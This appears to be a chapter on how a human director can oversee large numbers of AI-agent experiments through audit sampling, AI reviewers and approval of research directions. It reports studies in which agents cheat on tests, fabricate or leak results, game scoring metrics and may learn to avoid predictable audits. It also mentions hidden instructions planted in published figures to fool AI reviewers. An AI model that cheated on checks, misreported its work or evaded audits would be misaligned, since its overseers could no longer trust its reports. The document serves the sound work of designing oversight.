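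Auditors also have to agree in advance on what counts as a fault. In *FARS* (2026), human reviewers checked papers from a fully automated research system against the code, logs and raw outputs. They mentioned fabricated results 21 times and treated 16 of these cases as violations, but they treated only 4 of 31 problems of language and reasoning as violations. The same audits can therefore produce very different fault rates depending on which problems are counted.

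### From audits to hours

Suppose an organization has five reviewers who each audit for six hours a day, at 30 minutes per audit. They complete 60 audits a day, so 299 audits take five days, during which the agents run 50,000 more experiments. The table shows the work needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault in a continuing stream of experiments.

| Fault rate | Audits if reviewers spot every fault | Audits if they spot 60% | Working days at 60%, with five reviewers |
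|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 49 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 8.3 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 | 83 |

With 10,000 experiments a day, these reviewers have an audit budget of 0.6%. Researchers who study how to monitor untrusted AI use much the same quantity, often a few percent or less. *Interrogation Protocols for AI Control* (Pramod, Khoriaty and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of honest actions that reviewers can audit.

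Half an hour is also short for a full audit. Longer audits might be worthwhile, because raising the share of faults that reviewers spot from 60% to 90% helps as much as hiring 50% more reviewers.

Auditing a random sample can show how common faults are, but it corrects few of them. Auditing 0.6% of the experiments will correct, at best, about 0.6% of the faulty ones. If 5% are faulty and the director will tolerate only 1%, random audits would have to cover 80% of all experiments, even with perfect auditors. Finding out why the faults happen and fixing the script or instruction behind them usually takes far less work.

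### Choosing what to audit

In a simple random sample, every experiment has the same chance of being audited. This is fair and easy to analyse, but a small sample can miss a whole type of work. If 1% of experiments involve medical data, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of including none of them.

*Stratified sampling* avoids this by dividing the experiments into groups and sampling each one separately. It is especially useful when fault rates differ between groups, and they differ greatly between AI agents. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gave agents small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120.

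A director should group experiments by type of task as well as by model, because the same model can cheat much more on some tasks than on others. In Ghosh's *Truthgate* (2026), the same Claude model cheated on 39 of 90 tasks that each contained one wrong test. The tasks and instructions differed from Ozer and Nti's, and this evidently had a large effect. *CheatBench* (2026) also reports that agents that rarely cheat in one category can cheat often in another.

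Reviewers need to weight the results of a stratified sample if they audit a larger share of some strata than others. Suppose 1,000 of the day's experiments are open-ended and 9,000 are narrow. Reviewers audit 30 of each and find faults in nine of the open-ended experiments and one of the narrow ones. The unweighted fault rate is 10 in 60, or 17%. But each audited open-ended experiment represents about 33 experiments and each narrow one represents 300, so the weighted estimate is 300 faulty experiments of each kind, or 6% overall.

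In *sequential* sampling, the results so far determine how many more audits to do. If a quarter of the experiments are faulty, the first fault will turn up after four audits on average, and the reviewers can stop to look for the cause. But ruling out a 1% fault rate still takes 299 audits, even if none of them finds a fault. The director should set the stopping rule in advance, since reviewers who stop whenever the results look good will report a fault rate that is too low.

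Finally, software can give each experiment a suspicion score and send the highest-scoring ones to reviewers. If 100 of 10,000 experiments are faulty and half of those are among the 500 with the highest scores, auditing 60 of the 500 at random will find about six faults. Auditing 60 of all 10,000 at random would find 0.6 on average. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) combines such a score with sequential sampling to keep the overall share of uncorrected errors below a target with as few audits as possible. The method makes no assumptions about how errors are distributed, but it assumes that an audit catches and corrects every error.

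### Why some audits must stay random

Auditing the highest-scoring experiments can find more faults than random sampling, but it gives no information about the faults it misses. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) describes how to remedy this for any filter by randomly sampling what it left out. Suppose reviewers audit the 40 highest-scoring experiments each day and 20 random ones from the rest. If all 300 random audits are clean after 15 days, the rule of three puts the fault rate among the low-scoring experiments below 1%, or about 100 faulty experiments a day. This bound holds only if the audits are accurate and nobody has adjusted the score in response to their results.

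Without random audits, the director also can't track the fault rate over time. If reviewers find twice as many faults this month, the agents may have got worse, or the score used to select experiments for review may have got better. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), auditors question the people responsible for AI-assisted research to see whether they understand it. The auditors choose most cases themselves and can drop any of these that look low-risk, but they must complete every audit selected at random. This rule is sensible because dropping cases that look low-risk would make the random sample selective.

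Agents can also learn to avoid audits that are triggered by a predictable score. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies what models report about the factors behind their answers. In 600 simulated cases, when audits depended on what the report disclosed, hiding factors was the best strategy in 26% to 40% of cases, depending on the scoring method. When a tenth of the auditing did not depend on the report, telling the truth was best in 98.4% of cases. This result is encouraging for a director with few reviewers, but the simulation assumes that agents always choose the best strategy, and real agents may not.

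The evidence of avoidance in actual training is weaker. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models to earn high scores from an imperfect scoring model. Targeted audits checked an answer if its score exceeded a second model's score by a set amount. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below that threshold, an excess of 3.7% compared with 0.1% under random audits, but this difference could be due to chance. Per audit, targeted auditing improved the trained model about as much as random auditing.

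### Faults that come in groups

Faults tend to come in groups because experiments often share scripts and data, and because agents copy one another's cheats, as Vaid found. This grouping doesn't weaken a simple random sample of a fixed set of experiments, since the chance of finding a fault depends only on how many experiments are faulty. But it matters a lot if reviewers also choose experiments to audit in groups.

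Suppose 10,000 experiments come in 100 batches of 100, and one whole batch used the wrong data. Reviewers may prefer to audit ten experiments from each of 30 batches, since they then have to learn only 30 sets of code. But the chance that they open the bad batch is just 30%, whereas 300 audits spread at random would have a 95% chance of finding a fault. Statisticians describe the loss with the *design effect*,

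1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of audits per batch and *ρ* measures how alike the experiments in a batch are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten audits per batch and *ρ* = 1, the design effect is 10, so 300 audits are worth only 30.

Faults can also cluster in time. An average fault rate of 1% could mean that 20% of experiments fail on one day in twenty, for example after a faulty software update. Five days of audits would then have only about a 23% chance of including a bad day. Auditing a few experiments every day is therefore safer than doing a thorough audit once a quarter.

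Shared errors can also make reviewers' work easier. If an audit finds that one experiment used the wrong data file, and the organization has recorded which files each run used, software can immediately list the other 99 experiments that used it.

### When the prospect of an audit deters

Tax offices audit few people, partly in the hope that the risk of an audit will keep the rest honest. In the simplest model, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. If reviewers audit 0.6% of cases and spot 60% of the cheating in them, the chance of detection is 0.36%, so the penalty would have to be about 280 times the gain.

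Reviewers are more likely to catch an agent that cheats repeatedly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of 20 controls and spots 80% of the deficiencies in them. Any given deficiency then has a 32% chance of being found in one audit and a 69% chance over three. If reviewers had a 0.36% chance of catching cheating in any one experiment, they would have a 30% chance of catching an agent that cheats in 100 experiments and a 97% chance if it cheats in 1,000.

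*Inspection games* model an inspector with limited resources and someone who gains from breaking the rules. In an early version by Melvin Dresher, described in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. The other player can count the inspections and so knows when none are left. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule in advance, the other player obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. Reviewers of automated experiments therefore shouldn't use up the day's audits early, at least if the agents can tell when none are left.

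Heavier penalties may achieve less than one would expect. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a game between an AI model that solves problems and an auditor who gains by catching bad answers. If the model is nearly always honest, audits are a waste of effort, so the auditor stops auditing and cheating pays again. At the point where neither side gains by changing, the share of honest answers is

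(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

The penalty for cheating doesn't appear in this formula. If the auditor gains 10 from a catch, loses 1 per audit and loses nothing from false alarms, 90% of answers are honest. A heavier penalty leaves that figure unchanged and only lets the auditor check less often. The equilibrium isn't generally stable, so real behaviour could swing back and forth. A director can avoid the problem by setting a fixed audit rate and paying reviewers for careful audits, whether or not they find anything.

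Much of this may not carry over to AI agents. An agent that exists for only one task faces no consequences afterwards, so an audit can affect it mainly through training or through information about audits in its instructions.

The frequency of audits during training seems to matter. Wang and colleagues varied how often they audited answers while keeping the expected penalty constant. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to those of the untrained starting model 66.6% of the time with no audits, 67.2% when 2% of answers were audited with severe penalties, and 71.4% when 20% were audited with mild penalties. This may be partly because a few enormous penalties make training erratic.

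Warning agents in their instructions that their work will be reviewed has mixed effects on cheating. On 60 of Ghosh's tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times without a warning, 8 times when told that an AI would review the session, and 6 times when told that a person would review the work. Ozer and Nti found no statistically reliable effect overall from mentioning a human auditor. The warning cut cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol from 97% to 75% but had no effect on two other models in the main experiment. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), telling agents that an auditor read their chat doubled the number of posts about their own tasks but reduced cheating only slightly. Most of the posts pointed out the faulty test, so the agents may have treated the auditor as somebody to report to.

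A plain rule worked better than any threat. In Ghosh's tests, cheating fell to one case in 60 with the instruction "Do not special-case tests to make them pass", though it doesn't mention checking. When Ozer and Nti told agents that the specification took priority over a contradictory test and that they could report the conflict, none of the 280 attempts involved cheating. This suggests that much of the cheating came from unclear instructions, and that agents weren't calculating their chances of being caught. However, a similar rule failed in Vaid's experiments. Announcing audits takes almost no effort and is worth doing, but a director shouldn't count on it to deter cheating.

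### Checking 1% of the human genome

The Human Genome Project, which read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA, was successfully audited by sampling. Its standard allowed less than one error per 10,000 letters, but the sequencing centres mostly checked this themselves. Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues (2004), in *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence*, audited 197 pieces of DNA totalling 34 million letters, about 1.2% of the finished sequence. They sequenced each piece again, combined the new data with the old and compared the result with the centre's submission.

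The stratified sample included pieces from seven centres in proportion to what each had finished every month. All seven met the standard, but their error rates ranged from one letter in about 25,000 to one in 154,000, and quality was most strongly related to which centre had done the work. Overall, Schmutz and colleagues estimated less than one wrong letter per 100,000, ten times better than required.

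The audit was much less informative about large errors, those affecting at least 50 letters in a row. It found 466 errors of all sizes, enough to estimate their overall frequency to within about 9% if they occurred independently. Only 13 were large, and chance could easily have produced anything from 7 to 22, so the estimate of one large error per six million letters is rough. That rate implies about 470 in the whole sequence, but the true number could plausibly be 250 or 800, and the audit couldn't locate the ones outside the sample.

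Schmutz and colleagues also warned against applying their results to the whole genome. They had sampled work from 2001 and 2002, when methods were still improving, and earlier work probably contained more errors. Two other large centres had only a computer check of existing data. That check found far fewer errors, but it can't detect all those that new sequencing reveals. Nobody audited the 6% of the genome that came from many smaller contributors. If a director's reviewers skip old, awkward or minor experiments, their audit will have the same gaps.

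### A random stream at the Large Hadron Collider

Particle physicists use a score to choose nearly all the data they keep. Bunches of protons cross inside the ATLAS detector 40 million times a second, far too often to record them all. Toffolin (2026), in *The ATLAS Trigger System*, describes the automatic system, called the *trigger*, that selects which crossings to keep. Custom electronics first cut the rate to about 100,000 a second. Software on some 60,000 processor cores then examines those crossings in more detail, typically within 300 milliseconds, and keeps about 3,000 a second for the main physics data.

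The trigger discards the rest permanently, so a badly designed rule could throw away a discovery. ATLAS therefore also records some crossings regardless of what happened in them. *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* (2024) gives the rate as about 10 a second. ATLAS records them exactly one lap of the accelerator after an energetic collision, so the sample reflects how often protons collide in each pair of bunches but doesn't depend on what the recorded crossings contain. Physicists use these data to study the detector and to model background noise.

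Special runs test the trigger itself. *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020) describes samples that combine extra energetic collisions with some random ones. Because physicists know how likely each event was to be selected, they can weight the events to recover what an unselected sample would have looked like, as reviewers can with stratified audits.

The CMS particle physics experiment stores many collisions only as compact records of a few kilobytes. For a random sample of about 1%, it also keeps the full data, according to *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment via data scouting* (2024), so physicists can see what the compact records lose. A director of AI experiments could similarly have reviewers compare a random 1% of agents' summaries with the complete records.

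A random sample of ten crossings a second is only one in four million, but it adds up to 864,000 in a day of continuous running, which is plenty to measure anything common. A process that occurs once in a billion crossings would appear in that sample about once every three years. Physicists therefore rely on the trigger to catch rare events and on the random sample to understand ordinary ones. They can design a trigger because they have a good idea from theory of what an interesting collision looks like, whereas a director often has no comparable description of a bad experiment.

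### Rare faults and patterns across experiments

Sampling works best for common faults. If 30% of experiments involve cheating, five reviewers who audit 300 experiments in a week will estimate that rate to within about five percentage points, provided they recognize the cheating. That is accurate enough to decide whether to trust a type of work. If a fault affects one run in 10,000, the same reviewers would probably find nothing for months, and their clean record would not be very reassuring if the faulty run had trained the next model.

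Some problems don't show up in any single experiment. Suppose an agent runs the same comparison twice under different names and reports only the better result. Each run may pass an audit, and a reviewer would have to see both to notice the problem. If reviewers audit 0.6% of experiments, the chance that both runs are in the sample is 0.006², or about one in 28,000. For a 95% chance of drawing both, they would have to audit 9,747 of the 10,000 experiments. Even if 100 experiments shared a suspicious pattern and any two were enough to reveal it, a day's audits would include two or more of them only 12% of the time. Software that compares the settings of all 10,000 runs could find the duplicates in minutes, but only if someone had thought to look for them.

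## Checks by software and by AI reviewers

The usual proposal for dealing with these limits is to have machines check every experiment, while people check the machines instead of individual experiments. Machine review is cheap enough for this. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a journal run by AI agents that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 experiments would cost about $370.

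The plan depends on how good the checks are. Software can reliably check whether a number in a report matches the log. Deciding whether that number supports the agent's conclusion takes judgement, and an AI reviewer can get this wrong just as the agent can.

### What a fixed procedure can establish

A *mechanical check*, such as a proof checker, a software test or a rerun, follows a fixed procedure and needs no judgement once somebody has set it up. Each check tests one narrow property.

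A proof checker establishes that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Gusev and Bernal Neira count comparing the formal statement with the intended one as part of the human review of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, reports a gap between the formal version and the stated theorem in OpenAI's preprint on matrix multiplication. People may also learn very little from a checked proof. Torres describes mathematicians trying to extract a readable proof from a formally verified certificate that nobody yet understands.

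Rerunning the code shows whether it produces the reported numbers. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran the code for the first drafts of five papers by agents and reproduced the numbers in all of them. The reviewer still asked for major revisions to four, mainly because of how the agents had interpreted the numbers. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that gave different results. Another presented a gain from adding embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the data), although scrambled embeddings had changed the results just as much. The agent had written a rule for this situation before it saw the results, but didn't apply it. Software could have applied the rule if the agent had written it in code instead of prose.

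The checking software can be faulty too, like the program that accepted invalid steps in Gusev and Bernal Neira's optimization results. A bug in a check that covers all 10,000 experiments can let the same error through in every one, whereas a bug in a single experiment usually spoils only that result. Reviewers with only a few hours should probably spend some of that time on the checks.

Many systems combine fixed rules with AI judgement. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi et al., 2026) describes agents that supervise reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Fixed rules raise an alarm when a calculation produces an invalid number or when several evaluations in a row bring no new best score. AI models assess ambiguous signs, such as a fall in the variety of the trained model's answers, which can mean trouble or normal progress. Three agents then diagnose the problem separately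 before reading one another's proposals. In one 14.7-day run, the system recovered from 11 failures, and the share of programming tasks that the trained model solved at the first attempt rose from 52% to 65%. But the evaluation was fixed, and the researchers kept control of the objectives. The system can keep a run working even if nobody checks whether the evaluation measures the right thing.

### Thousands of experiments on websites

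Internet companies have run thousands of experiments at once for more than a decade. In an *online controlled experiment*, or A/B test, software randomly shows visitors either the existing page or a changed one and compares what the two groups do. The travel site Booking.com said in 2017 that it ran more than 1,000 such tests at any time. Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu, who led experimentation at Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn, wrote in 2020 that each company ran more than 20,000 a year.

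Nobody watches each of these tests. Software tracks *guardrail metrics*, such as loading time, crashes and revenue, which a test must not harm by more than a set amount. A new test often starts with a small share of visitors, and if it crosses a limit, the software can alert its owner or shut it down. The shutdown is an automatic gate. It works well because a bad web page usually does measurable harm within hours, and the company can switch back to the old page.

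The software also checks whether each version got the expected number of visitors. Suppose a test should split a million visitors evenly, but the records show 502,000 on one side and 498,000 on the other. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 16,000 tests, though most people would see nothing wrong. The new page might be crashing on some phones before the software can count the visit, which would make the comparison between the remaining visitors unfair. Microsoft researchers reported in 2019 that about 6% of the company's tests had such a *sample-ratio mismatch*.

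This check is valuable because it can detect a problem even when nobody knows the cause. A director of AI experiments can use the same check. If agents start 500 runs with a change and 500 without, and results arrive from only 430 of the changed runs but 495 of the unchanged ones, somebody should find out what happened to the 70 missing changed runs before trusting the average result.

These checks don't determine which measure an experiment should use. In one test on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave people very poor results. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. The bug therefore looked like an improvement by both measures. Microsoft's researchers concluded that Bing should instead aim to have people come back more often.

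Working out a better measure took expert judgement, but Bing could then use it in thousands of later tests. Simple, comparable experiments suit automatic checking mainly because a few hours of thought about one measure can serve all of them, since they involve the same website and the same kind of visitors. In open-ended research, each experiment may need its own measure, in which case the human effort again grows with the number of experiments.

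Some AI research comes close to the website model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception, and scored the methods on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for, in a separate test with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues consider such work comparatively safe to automate because success is measured with an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. But fallible people wrote and chose the benchmarks, so the additional tests are better evidence that a fix works than the objectivity of any one score.

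### Agents that don't question the measure

Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, describe more than 220 experiments by agents on Amazon's book recommendations over twelve weeks. One of the two projects sorted millions of books into groups, subgroups and smaller subgroups. The agent's main score was

0.5 × *L*<sub>1</sub> + 0.3 × *L*<sub>2</sub> + 0.2 × *L*<sub>3</sub>,

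where each *L* measures how similar the books in a group are at one of the three levels.

The agent found it could raise this score by making more and smaller groups. Many of the deepest groups ended up with a single book, which counts as perfectly similar to itself but doesn't help people browse. The researchers limited how the agent could build the hierarchy and added measures of genre and group size. Over 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, the agent raised its main score from 0.348 to 0.735 but never met all three criteria at once. It also never asked whether the targets were feasible. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the criteria were in conflict and designed a solution outside the model.

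No tampering check would have found this problem, because the agent couldn't change the code that calculated the score. People found it by looking at the results between runs. Chandran and colleagues expect such human checks to remain necessary and call the general problem unsolved.

Their other project gives some reason for optimism. An agent noticed that about 83% of the books had no embedding and so could never appear as recommendations. It added a way to cover them, although nobody had asked for this and its score didn't reward it. The agent could notice the gap because its instructions included statistics about the data. Directors who give agents such information as well as a score may therefore get useful improvements that the score doesn't measure.

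AI reviewers also helped find bugs. One agent rewrote each training script before the script ran, and it corrected 14 bugs the first time it was used. One of those bugs would have made a job meant for eight processors run on a single processor for more than ten hours. A reviewer can recognize execution faults like these from the code without knowing what the experiment is for.

A director can test a measure before relying on it by removing what it is supposed to depend on. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) does this for benchmarks in which agents analyse biological data. When the researchers withdrew the evidence behind the correct answers, Claude agents still earned 77% of one benchmark's credit, so their score on it can't show that they used the evidence. The agents noticed that the evidence was missing, but often didn't change their answers. Harmless edits, such as shuffling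 the cells and renaming them, changed the answers no more often than a rerun did.

### 936 agents check one another's work

The largest test of AI review so far is a study by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, published in November 2026. According to Maier, 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked for twelve weeks and produced 936 studies, most of them experiments on small language models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents exchanged about 9,500 messages, reviewed one another's work and founded the journal whose reviews cost four cents each.

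The agents were good at checking numbers. They kept a record that linked 1.92 million reported figures to the files behind them. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Agents reported support for the main hypothesis in only 22.6% of all the studies, so they were at least willing to report failures.

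Reviewers that read only the text did much worse. The journal's referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts are broken, an objection from such a referee raises the chance that a draft is broken from 50% to about 52%, so a director would learn almost nothing from it. With only 16 pairs, the true rates could be quite different. All 21 text-only AI judges tested also failed a basic test with scrambled text.

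Access to the code made a large difference in finding problems. During an outage that stopped the referees, the journal's editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that answers had leaked into its test and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

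A guest editor turned 276 referee criticisms into scripts that ran on the studies' data. Of 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the headline conclusion, as did 24 of 120 minor ones. A director who rejected a study after every major criticism and ignored the minor ones would have been wrong about half the time on the major criticisms and missed a false conclusion in a fifth of the minor cases. Scripts let software test an AI reviewer's criticism against the data, but someone still has to check that the script tests what the reviewer meant.

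*Beyond fabrication* (2026) gives another reason to check more than the text. An AI judge compared papers by nine research agents with the underlying work and found that the paper and the code disagreed in 52% of the relevant checks. This rate ranged from 0% for the best agent to 84% for the worst. In 38% of another set of checks, the judge couldn't trace the reported numbers to their origin. Obvious misconduct was rare, with invented values written directly into the code in only about 1% of checks. These figures include the judge's own mistakes, but ordinary software could find many of the discrepancies, such as a wrong number of training passes.

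Neither reruns nor recalculation helped much with interpretation. In the 936-agent study, 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. If an agent measures a gain of half a point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 1.5, the change may do nothing, or it may bring a gain of more than a point. A director who reads "no effect" could therefore abandon a good idea. Software could prevent many such mistakes by allowing "no effect" only when the whole interval lies inside a range the director has defined as negligible in advance.

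Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. Some plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of AI self-improvement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the same kind of mistake at the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and then reported this as a key finding about the models. A count of empty answers would have exposed both errors. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

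Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. The claim about rigour is based on ratings by two Gemini models, which read only the text of 202 agent studies and similar human papers and scored the agents' work about two points higher out of ten. The whole advantage came from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories were not significantly different from the human papers. This is some evidence that replication helps, but it would be more convincing if the judges had run the code.

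Google's ScientistTwo has a similar problem. Its papers outscore human papers accepted at leading conferences, but the scores come mainly from AI reviewers (Torres, 2026, *No. 027*).

The finding about novelty has better support. In continual learning, the study of how models can keep learning without forgetting, 20% of 125 agent studies introduced a new concept, such as a method or measure, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. The human papers all came from major conferences, which favour novel work when selecting papers, so the real gap is probably smaller. Checks can remove bad results but don't add good ideas. In controlled trials, agents that saw one another's scores converged on approaches close to one that scored well early.

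### Nine reviewers, about two votes

If one AI reviewer is unreliable, a director might use nine and take a vote. This works well only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Let *ρ* be the average correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if all the reviewers fail on the same cases. Then *n* reviewers are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. This is the number of reviewers divided by the design effect, which also measures how much reviewers lose by auditing similar experiments. With nine reviewers and a correlation of 0.44, the result is 9/4.52, or about two. Adding more reviewers hardly helps, because the value can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is about 2.3 here.

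The figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven developers. In the main task, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The correlation of 0.44 comes from a task in which models picked the better of two replies. The best single model was more accurate than the panel in three of four tests and about equally accurate in the other.

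Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions in the main task and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* also warns that methods can be confidently wrong when they treat AI judges as independent.

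Using models from different developers reduced the correlation between their mistakes only slightly, from an average of about 0.44 for models from the same developer to 0.39. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their mistakes slightly more alike, and more sophisticated ways of weighting their votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

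These are older models doing short classification tasks, and Kohli acknowledges that reviews of code or longer work may differ. Some of the "mistakes" may also be reasonable answers to questions that people disagree on. But on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth about four to six votes, so one careful human opinion may add more than several extra AI reviewers.

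Adding reviewers also can't make up for a skill that they all lack. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard for Epoch AI's employees. In an earlier round by Hong and colleagues, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on open-ended ones that involve judgement. Deciding what an experiment's result means also takes judgement, though these tasks weren't reviews of experiments.

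Giving reviewers different jobs and information will probably help more than adding reviewers. One could rerun the code, another could inspect the raw data, and a third could look for a different explanation. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) describes a system for finding weaknesses in encryption that uses a "blind, zero-import verification wall" to separate its critics from the agents that explore new ideas. The paper argues that programmers can safely share everything because common tests settle whether code works, whereas open discussion in research can produce agreement too early. Separate roles alone do not guarantee independent review. Torres summarizes an account from a protein-design competition in which a reviewer agent helped but sometimes shared the other agents' assumptions.

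People have also begun to manipulate AI reviewers. Torres mentions published figures that contained hidden instructions to these reviewers. An instruction that fools one of the nine reviewers may well fool the others too.

### Measuring how often AI reviewers are wrong

A director can measure an AI reviewer's error rate by giving it experiments with known faults. People first audit some experiments thoroughly and keep the sound ones. They then copy these, plant a fault in each copy and mix both versions into the reviewer's normal work. Let *d* be the share of planted faults that the reviewer catches and *a* the share of sound experiments that it wrongly flags. The true fault rate among all experiments is then approximately

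(share flagged − *a*) / (*d* − *a*).

Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of planted faults, wrongly flags 5% of sound experiments, and flags 1,200 of the day's 10,000 experiments in total. The estimated fault rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 9.3%. That implies 933 faulty experiments, of which the reviewer caught 747 and missed 186. Its other 453 flags are false alarms. If the 80% was measured on 100 planted faults, it is accurate to within about eight percentage points. For the text-only referees in the 936-agent study, the denominator, *d* − *a*, was only 1/16, so any error in the numerator would grow sixteenfold and the estimate would be useless.

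Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, because people tend to plant the kinds they already know. The director can check this by having people audit a random sample of the experiments the AI reviewer passed. In the example, 300 such audits should find about six faults. If they find 20, the planted faults have made the reviewer look better than it is.

The people doing these audits also need good tools. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), scientists had up to an hour to find planted errors in a research report. Among those who had only the report and its code, one of 21 findings matched a planted error. Others could also question an AI agent with access to the full record of the work, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. The remaining findings may include real problems that nobody planted, so these figures aren't error rates. Still, the large difference suggests that a quick human reading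 is a poor standard for judging an AI reviewer.

A director can test an AI reviewer's judgment of whether an idea is interesting or likely to be true only by measuring how well it agrees with people, who often disagree with one another, because there is no planted error for it to find. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that automated reviewers agreed only weakly with the ratings 6,749 scientists gave to AI-generated ideas. A small model trained on those ratings beat leading models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human reviewers.

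Planted faults can also show whether a second reviewer is worth having. If the first reviewer misses 20 of 100 faults and the second catches 12 of those, the two together miss eight. If the second catches just one, it misses nearly the same faults as the first, and the director would do better to look for a different kind of check. Either result may change with a new model, so the organization has to repeat the test with new faults each time it switches.

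## Whether approving research directions in bulk is control

A director who can't follow 10,000 experiments a day might still decide what the experiments are about, a decision that the human or AI reviewers checking them don't make. Suppose agents propose 500 research directions every Monday, with a page of reasons for each, and the director spends four hours that morning approving them. That leaves about 29 seconds per direction, ten times as long as the director would have for each experiment. Every experiment that week would then belong to a direction the director had approved. But the approvals amount to control only if the director would have noticed a bad direction and stopped it.

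### What an uninformed approval is worth

The director in this example has formal authority over all 500 directions, because none can go ahead without the director's approval. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives a simple model of how much real authority comes with formal authority.

In the model, a director and an agent each try to find out which of several possible projects are worth doing. The director succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. An informed director picks the project they like best, which is worth *B* to them. An uninformed director approves whatever the agent proposes, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. The agent proposes its own favourite, which on average gives the director only a fraction *α* of *B*. The better their aims match, the closer *α* is to 1. Leaving out the cost of getting informed,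 which Aghion and Tirole subtract, the director's expected benefit is

*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B*.

The first term comes from projects the director chose, and the second from projects the agent chose and the director only signed.

If the director has time to become properly informed about 100 directions, *E* is 0.5 with 200 proposals and 0.01 with 10,000. If *e* is 0.9, the agent's choice prevails in 45% of cases with 200 proposals and in 89% with 10,000. The share that the director actually decides falls from 50% to 1%, although the director's formal authority stays the same. In the remaining cases, neither of them is informed and nothing goes ahead.

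The table shows the director's expected benefit as a share of *B*, again with *e* at 0.9.

| Match between aims (*α*) | *E* = 0.5 | *E* = 0.1 | *E* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 93% | 87% | 86% |
| 0.6 | 77% | 59% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 26% | 19% |

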